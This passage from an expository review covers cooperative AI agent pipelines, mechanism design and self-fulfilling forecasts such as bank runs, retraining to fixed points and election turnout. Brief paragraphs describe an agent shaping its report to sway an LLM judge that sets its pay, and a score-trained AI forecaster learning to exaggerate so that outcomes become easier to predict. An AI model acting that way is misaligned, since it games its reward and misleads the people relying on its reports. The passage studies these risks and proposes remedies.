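*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) also automated the search for cooperative behavior. One LLM writes a program that controls every agent in a small simulated world. A second, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as the researcher. It rewrites the first LLM's instructions, tools and feedback, and keeps any change that improves the result. In the Cleanup game, ten agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent loses points for cleaning. These are average results with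 Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs.

| Version | Group's points per step | Worst-off agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1.93 | −159 |
| Search for the highest group total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Search for the best result for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |

When the goal was the group total, some agents always cleaned while others ate. When the goal was to help the worst-off agent, the researcher model introduced a way to share the work in all four runs, usually by having agents take turns. This lowered the group's total by only 1 percent when Gemini wrote the programs, but by about 18 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

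But Gallego acknowledges that a single program runs all ten agents, so none of them can refuse to clean. The search found a good work schedule, which is useful to someone who owns all ten agents. If the agents had different owners, any owner could save points by having their agent skip a turn at the river, and nothing in the program would prevent it. The search has no equivalent of the strategy-proofness condition. Gallego leaves agents that run different programs to future work.

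### New models and strategic agents

CoopEval's selection test is encouraging because competition made cooperation more common when a mechanism was in place and less common without one. But the test used six fixed models, and a new one could behave differently, as successive versions of OpenAI's small models did in Affonso's tests. Tewolde and colleagues also leave open what would happen with agents trained specifically for these games, including agents trained to exploit the others.

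Results that rest on a proof should hold up better than results that rest on a model's habits, such as its tendency to trust a stranger's record, which could change with the next release. If a signed contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does, a more capable agent that tries to maximize its points should be even more likely to cooperate.

Approximate guarantees are riskier with software than with people. Few human bidders would look for the small profit from lying that remains in a RegretNet auction. But Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in 2002 that an expert has to write a manipulative reporting program only once, and anyone can then copy it to large numbers of agents. Designers should therefore search thoroughly for profitable lies before anyone relies on a mechanism for AI agents, and again whenever the agents improve.

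LLMs add another weak point when they act as judges. Suppose an agent writes a report recommending a supplier, and an LLM later judges the advice and sets the agent's pay. The agent can then write the report to influence the judge. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proves how much this can reduce the reward for honesty. If the verdict can change the agent's pay by up to $100, and the report can shift the verdict probabilities by up to 5 percentage points, the reward can shrink by as much as 2 × $100 × 0.05 = $10. Raising the pay does not help, because the reward for manipulation rises in proportion. The remedy is to base each agent's pay on evidence that its own report cannot affect, such as a later audit of the supplier.

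## When publishing a prediction changes the outcome

Forecasts about people can be hard to trust because the people concerned can read and act on them. Someone who reads that most of the town will join a boycott may join for that reason, while a forecast of a crowded beach may lead people to stay at home. A prediction is performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it is about. Coordination problems are especially prone to this effect because everyone wants to know what the others will do, and a public forecast gives them all the same answer.

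### A run on a healthy bank

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He illustrated it with a bank run, which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) describes as a parable and not a real case. A rumor spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so customers hurry to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Each customer has good reason to withdraw, because anyone who waits while the others withdraw may get nothing.

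A careful forecast could do the same damage as a rumor. Economists had already asked whether a public forecast about people could be right. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a forecast in ways that make it wrong (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon proved that a correct public forecast can exist.

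Let *p* be the forecast percentage of people who will do something, and let *R*(*p*) be the percentage who do it after the forecast is published. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so without jumps it must equal the forecast for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 100.

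The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it, and its conclusion may not hold under different assumptions. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Three forecasts that would all come true

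There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose 10 percent of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week whatever they read, and another 10 percent will leave it there whatever they read. Each of the other 80 percent withdraws if the published forecast of withdrawals reaches a personal threshold, and these thresholds range evenly from 30 to 70 percent. Within that range, each extra point in the forecast adds 2 points to withdrawals:

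*R*(*p*) = 10 + 2 × (*p* − 30).

For lower forecasts, *R*(*p*) is 10, and for higher ones it is 90. On a graph this makes a rough S shape.

| Published forecast | Actual withdrawals | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | correct |
| 40% | 30% | too high |
| 50% | 50% | correct |
| 60% | 70% | too low |
| 90% | 90% | correct |

If the bank has enough cash to repay 40 percent of its customers, it survives when the forecaster publishes 10 percent and fails when the forecaster publishes either of the other correct forecasts, 50 or 90 percent. The forecast of 50 percent is unstable, because a small error grows if the forecaster keeps publishing the latest result as the new forecast. Starting from 51, the forecasts run 51, 52, 54, 58, 66, 82, 90. Starting from 49, they fall to 10.

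Accuracy is normally evidence that a forecaster knows something about the world, but in this example it shows only that people reacted to the forecast and that the forecast was one of the three that could come true. At a bank whose customers would expect an ordinary week if no forecast were published, 10 percent would withdraw their money. A program that published 90 percent for a hundred such banks would have a perfect record, but it would have ruined a hundred healthy banks. The first section's test of reliability, getting the answer right when it was not already available, would not distinguish this program from one with real foresight.

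The same mathematics applies to Granovetter's crowds. If everyone believes a forecast, the people who join are those whose thresholds are no higher than the forecast, so a public forecast is correct exactly when it is one of his equilibria. But publishing a forecast can move a crowd to an equilibrium it would not have reached by itself. The altered crowd stops at one rioter if left alone, but if all 100 people read and believe that everybody else will riot, they all will. A simulation that had correctly predicted one rioter for the crowd left alone would then be wrong.

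### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Congestion works the other way, because people want to avoid doing what others do. Suppose drivers can take a bridge or a tunnel, and a forecast that *p* percent will take the bridge leads 100 − *p* percent to take it. Only a forecast of 50 percent would be correct. If an app published a forecast of 80 percent, 20 percent of drivers would take the bridge, and if it then published 20 percent, 80 percent would take it.

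If all the drivers react the same way, there may be no correct forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that would apply if every driver avoided the bridge when the forecast was 50 percent or more and took it otherwise. A forecaster who keeps publishing the latest result as the next forecast will alternate between 100 and 0 percent forever. The fixed-point argument fails here because the outcome jumps at 50 percent.

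An inaccurate forecast can still be useful. If a water company predicts a shortage and the town saves enough water to avoid it, the prediction was wrong but the town is better off. Judging forecasters by accuracy would penalize that warning and reward a prediction of a bank's failure that caused the bank to fail.

### How much weight people give a public forecast

People usually have some information of their own besides a forecast. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models how they would combine the two. Each person picks a number and wants it to be close to both the truth and the numbers others pick. The parameter *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly people want to match others. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one.

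The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision *α* and the private signals have precision *β*, each person gives the public signal a weight of

*α* / [*α* + *β*(1 − *r*)].

Someone who cares only about the truth has an *r* of zero and weights each signal by its precision. As *r* rises, people give the public signal more weight. This is reasonable even when they know the forecast is poor, because everyone has seen it and no one can see the others' private estimates. The forecast is therefore a better guide to what others will do than to the truth.

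Suppose investors' own estimates of a share's value are typically off by $1 and a public forecast is typically off by $4, so their precisions are 1 and 1/16. The last column below shows how far investors' choices typically are from the true value.

| Situation | Weight on the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | $1.00 |
| Public forecast, no wish to match (*r* = 0) | 6% | $0.97 |
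| Public forecast, strong wish to match (*r* = 0.75) | 20% | $1.13 |

If investors used it sensibly, even this poor forecast would help a little. But when they want to match one another, publishing it would make them less accurate. With *r* at 0.75, publishing the forecast would improve their accuracy only if its typical error were below about $1.41.

Morris and Shin show that making the public signal slightly more precise does harm if *r* is above one half and

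*β*/*α* > 1 / [(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)].

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 8 when *r* is 0.75, so a small improvement in the public signal hurts only if people's own information is more than eight times as precise as that signal. This demanding condition helps explain why another paper called *Social Value of Public Information* has the subtitle "Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con".

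The model also treats matching others as a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, so society benefits only from accuracy. In most of the coordination problems discussed so far, matching is valuable in itself. Drivers would rather follow a badly informed announcement about which side of the road to use than have no announcement.

When people prefer to differ from one another, as when avoiding congestion, the result reverses and they give the public signal less weight than its precision warrants. A weak simulated forecast would therefore have the most influence on people who are trying to coordinate. Morris and Shin report that Australia responded to this sort of risk by switching from monthly to quarterly trade figures, because errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

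### Retraining on the results

An automated forecaster can respond to its own influence by retraining its model on new data, which include reactions to its last forecast. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining converges. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from using it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

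A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. An event has a 60 percent chance of happening if the public forecast is 50 percent, and each point added to the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance:

*R*(*p*) = 60 + 0.25 × (*p* − 50).

If a forecaster publishes 60 percent, the event happens 62.5 percent of the time. Publishing 62.5 percent raises the frequency to 63.1 percent, and repeated updates soon settle at 63.3 percent, the only forecast that matches the resulting frequency.

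The quarter of a point is the sensitivity, *ε*, which in general measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *γ* and *β* (not Morris and Shin's *β*) describe the penalty for errors. A large *γ* means the penalty rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting, and a large *β* means the slope of the penalty can change quickly. For a single forecast with a squared-error penalty, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. In the bridge example, a one-point change moves the outcome by exactly one point, and the forecasts swing back and forth forever.

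The theorem guarantees exactly one stable point, so it cannot apply where several forecasts would come true, as is usual in coordination problems. Retraining may still settle on a forecast in these cases, but which one depends on where it starts. In the bank example, retraining leads to an ordinary week if the model starts at 49 percent and to a run if it starts at 51 percent.

Stability is also a poor sign of quality. In the 60 percent example, publishing the stable forecast of 63.3 percent gives an average squared error of 0.232. Publishing 70 percent raises the true chance to 65 percent and lowers the error to 0.230. The exaggerated forecast scores better because the gain from making the event more predictable outweighs the penalty for overstating its chance by 5 points. A comment on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the general point that such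 a forecaster can score better both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict. Training an AI forecaster purely on its score may therefore teach it to exaggerate.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose adjusting the model during training as if its forecast had no effect on the outcome. The model then gets no reward for influencing the outcome, and in this example it would learn to publish 63.3. But when there are several fixed points, the method does not determine which is best.

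*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to a stable model that has the largest error of any available. Suppose the members of a club come to a meeting only if they expect it to go ahead. If the secretary forecasts a 0 percent chance, nobody comes, and if the secretary forecasts 100 percent, everybody does. If the secretary forecasts 50 percent, the outcome is random and the meeting goes ahead half the time. All three forecasts are correct about how often the meeting goes ahead, but the 50 percent forecast gives members no useful information, and either of the others would have had no error.

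Perdomo's 2025 paper gives a fuller answer to Morgenstern than the economists of 1954 could. It proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts, which match what happens on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. The forecaster may have to choose among several forecasts at random. If every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is 50 percent, the forecaster could publish 50 percent on half the days and just under 50 on the rest. The bridge would be empty on half the days and full on the others, so the forecasts would be right on average but useless every day. Perdomo similarly concludes that calibrated forecasts are always achievable but often undesirable.

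The error in Perdomo's method shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. Each observation is a forecast that people saw and reacted to, and conditions must stay the same from one to the next. That is realistic for traffic, where there is a new observation every day, but not for a revolution. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that algorithms in a large family reach stability if they keep learning from new results and do about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews variations on retraining, including one that slows it down to prevent large jumps, and warns that some methods may favor models with less varied data and so increase bias. Researchers have become good at finding stable forecasts, but in a coordination problem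 it is harder to determine which stable forecast people would want.

### False popularity

Whether publishing a prediction matters in practice depends on how strongly people react to it. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers published something false. In one, a music experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking of the songs. False popularity became real for most songs, but *Leading the Herd Astray* also reports that the market as a whole did not come to match the inverted ranking.

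*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how a market can recover from a false forecast. Many people may choose whatever is most popular, but if enough others choose what is best, the better option slowly becomes more popular, and later people then choose it for that reason too. This works for songs because a listener can enjoy a good song that nobody else likes. A bank customer gets no such reward for ignoring a run, so we should expect false forecasts to last longer in real coordination problems.

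People may also react differently to good and bad news. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes a field experiment by Muchnik and co-authors on more than 100,000 website comments, some of which received a false vote when they first appeared. A false positive vote led readers to add more positive votes. A false negative vote led to more votes of both kinds, with slightly more positive than negative, so it mostly failed to lower the comment's standing.

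Popularity figures can also change what people make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants built on one another's images. Those who could see which images were popular tended to start from the popular ones and made less radical changes, which reduced variety and delayed improvement. Repeatedly publishing predictions about which ideas will succeed might narrow the range of ideas in a similar way.

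### Election forecasts and turnout

Publishing an election prediction can win or lose votes for the leading side. A voter may join the side that is ahead (the bandwagon effect) or the side that is behind (the underdog effect). In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. A voter who thinks the result is certain may also stay home.

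*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning. The first presented 4,151 Americans with an imaginary Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55 percent of the vote expected 56.5 percent on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning, which describes the same polls, expected 64.6 percent. About 9 percent of those who saw only the chance of winning gave almost that same number when asked to estimate the vote share, so some people had confused the two.

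In an election game played for money, 1,171 people could pay $1 in each of five rounds to vote for their team. They gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it did not. The researchers set each team's published chance of winning at random. When that chance was 20 points above or below 50 percent, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower than at even odds. When it was 40 points above or below, voting was 6.9 points lower (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2). The published vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

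An effect of this size can change the result of a close election, but only if it lowers turnout more on one side than the other. Suppose 51 percent of a state supports candidate A and 49 percent supports B, and 60 percent of each side would normally vote. If a forecast of an easy win for A lowers turnout by 6.9 points on both sides, A still wins. If it lowers turnout only among A's supporters, A gets votes from 27.1 percent of the state and B from 29.4 percent, so B wins and the forecast is wrong. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players reacted differently when their team was ahead. They suggest that Democrats may have been more affected in 2016 because the websites that published such forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with the game.

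In the experiment with an imaginary Senate race, about 93 percent of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. There was only a slight sign that extreme forecasts put people off, which Westwood and colleagues treat as exploratory. Most of the effect appeared in the other experiment, where voting cost money. A simulated respondent that perfectly reproduced what people say about their plans would therefore have missed most of the effect.

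In real elections, the largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories where people voted after exit polls had come out. Morton and co-authors used a change in the voting rules to estimate that voting after the exit polls reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. An exit poll removes nearly all doubt about the result, so an ordinary forecast should have a smaller effect. Studies of elections in which American television networks announced a winner before voting had ended in the West generally found small effects.

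A forecasting error in 2018 gave some evidence that published predictions can move markets. On election night, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the House of Representatives. Their odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Traders probably followed the forecast, although some may have misread the same early counts independently.

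Prices in betting markets are public forecasts too. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a price affects behavior only when it becomes common knowledge, meaning people know that others have seen it and take it seriously. In one of its examples, a price rose from 19 to 50 percent in about a day, and people had to plan for an event that had seemed unlikely. The same price could fulfill itself by making a candidate look viable, or defeat itself by making supporters complacent and opponents more active.

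These people were reacting to polls, prices and download counts, and they might give more or less weight to a forecast they knew came from an AI model. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that people still follow the crowd when it includes bots, which is a reason not to assume they would ignore an AI model's forecast.

### Forecasting the effect of the forecast

One remedy is to predict what will happen under each possible announcement, including no announcement. For the bank, a forecaster would estimate all of *R*(*p*), not just one number. Simulated populations make this easy to attempt, since a researcher can add a forecast to every agent's prompt and repeat the simulation with different forecasts. But the agents would have to react to expectations as people do, and most agents in the repeated public goods games did not. Calibration helps only if the people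 in the human sample have read the same forecast. If they answered before it came out, the correction applies to how people behave without the forecast.

A forecaster could also publish the full set of predictions. This is honest, but a bank customer who reads that either 10 or 90 percent would come true if believed still has to guess which one the other customers will believe.

Publishing forecasts at random is a better way to measure *R*. A forecaster who covers 200 separate towns could publish the forecasts for 100 of them, chosen at random, and compare outcomes with the other 100. The average difference would be the effect of publication, and the unpublished forecasts would show how well the forecaster predicts when nobody is reacting. The method fails if people in one town read another town's forecast, or if there is only one group to study, as in a national election.

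The forecaster could instead seal the prediction, leave a dated copy with someone else and publish it after the event. This tests whether the forecaster can predict the outcome without influencing it, and is a sensible standard for anyone who says that a simulation can predict which equilibrium a group will reach. But a sealed forecast does not help people who need it to decide what to do. It also gives an advantage to anyone who sees it early, since they can trade on it or prepare for it while others cannot. A shorter delay can be a reasonable compromise. For example, withholding exit polls until everyone has voted deprives voters of very little and prevents the polls from affecting turnout.

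### A forecast as a recommendation

When any of several forecasts would come true if published, the publisher has to choose one, and admitting this and presenting the choice as a recommendation is more honest. A bank regulator could explain that a bank is sound, that it will survive if customers leave their money in it, and that customers have no reason to withdraw if they expect others to stay. Traffic lights work the same way, since drivers follow them because they expect other drivers to, even though nobody thinks a green light predicts traffic.

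Forecasts sometimes become recommendations without anyone intending it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a shared schedule for the industry. Gordon Moore said that something like this "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep pace with the trend. Suppliers and customers could then plan around the same dates.

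A recommendation works only if people will want to follow it once they expect others to, and only if it is consistent with the facts. If the bank has lost most of its customers' money, reassurance will protect it for a few days at most, and customers will not believe the regulator next time. A regulator who reassures the public about every bank, sound or not, gives customers no information. The regulator should therefore publish the evidence about the bank's accounts separately from its advice, so that others can check the evidence.

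Publishing a fact that people are mistaken about is less risky. In the climate survey described earlier, people greatly underestimated how many others were willing to contribute. Announcing the real figure could raise contributions by correcting that mistake, and the announcement would be true whether or not anyone acted on it. Published polls helped in this way in Andreoni and colleagues' tipping experiment. A simulated poll could do the same, but a wrong figure would replace one false belief with another.

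### Who chooses the outcome

Whoever publishes a trusted forecast in a coordination problem has some power to choose the outcome. In the battle of the sexes game, if both friends trust an app that predicts where people will meet, it can send them to Luigi's, A's favorite, every night. Its forecasts will always be right, and both friends will be better off than if they had missed each other, but A will get twice as much as B. Checking the app's accuracy would not reveal this imbalance, so an auditor would have to ask which other forecasts would also have come true and who would have gained from them.

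This can happen without the publisher intending it. A company that rewards its forecasting model for accuracy may end up with one whose predictions steer people toward whichever outcome is easiest to predict, even if they would prefer another. Anyone with enough money can also try to influence an outcome through a betting market. If a higher price brings a candidate more donors and volunteers, a wealthy supporter might accept losing money on bets to raise it.

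Competition between forecasters limits this power but also makes the forecasts less useful for coordination, since conflicting forecasts give people no common expectation. Competition may also be weaker than it looks. Suppose most people ask one of a few LLMs which messaging app their friends will switch to. If the models have similar training and give the same answer, that answer will act as a public forecast even though each person asked in private, and nobody will have chosen the result or be responsible for it.

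When the same choice comes up repeatedly, the publisher can share out the advantage, for example by letting a public coin toss pick the restaurant each time. For one-time group decisions, the members can vote on which outcome the publisher should announce, as Koster's players voted on rules for sharing their fund. The forecaster should then work out which announcements would come true and how each would affect the people involved, and let those people choose.
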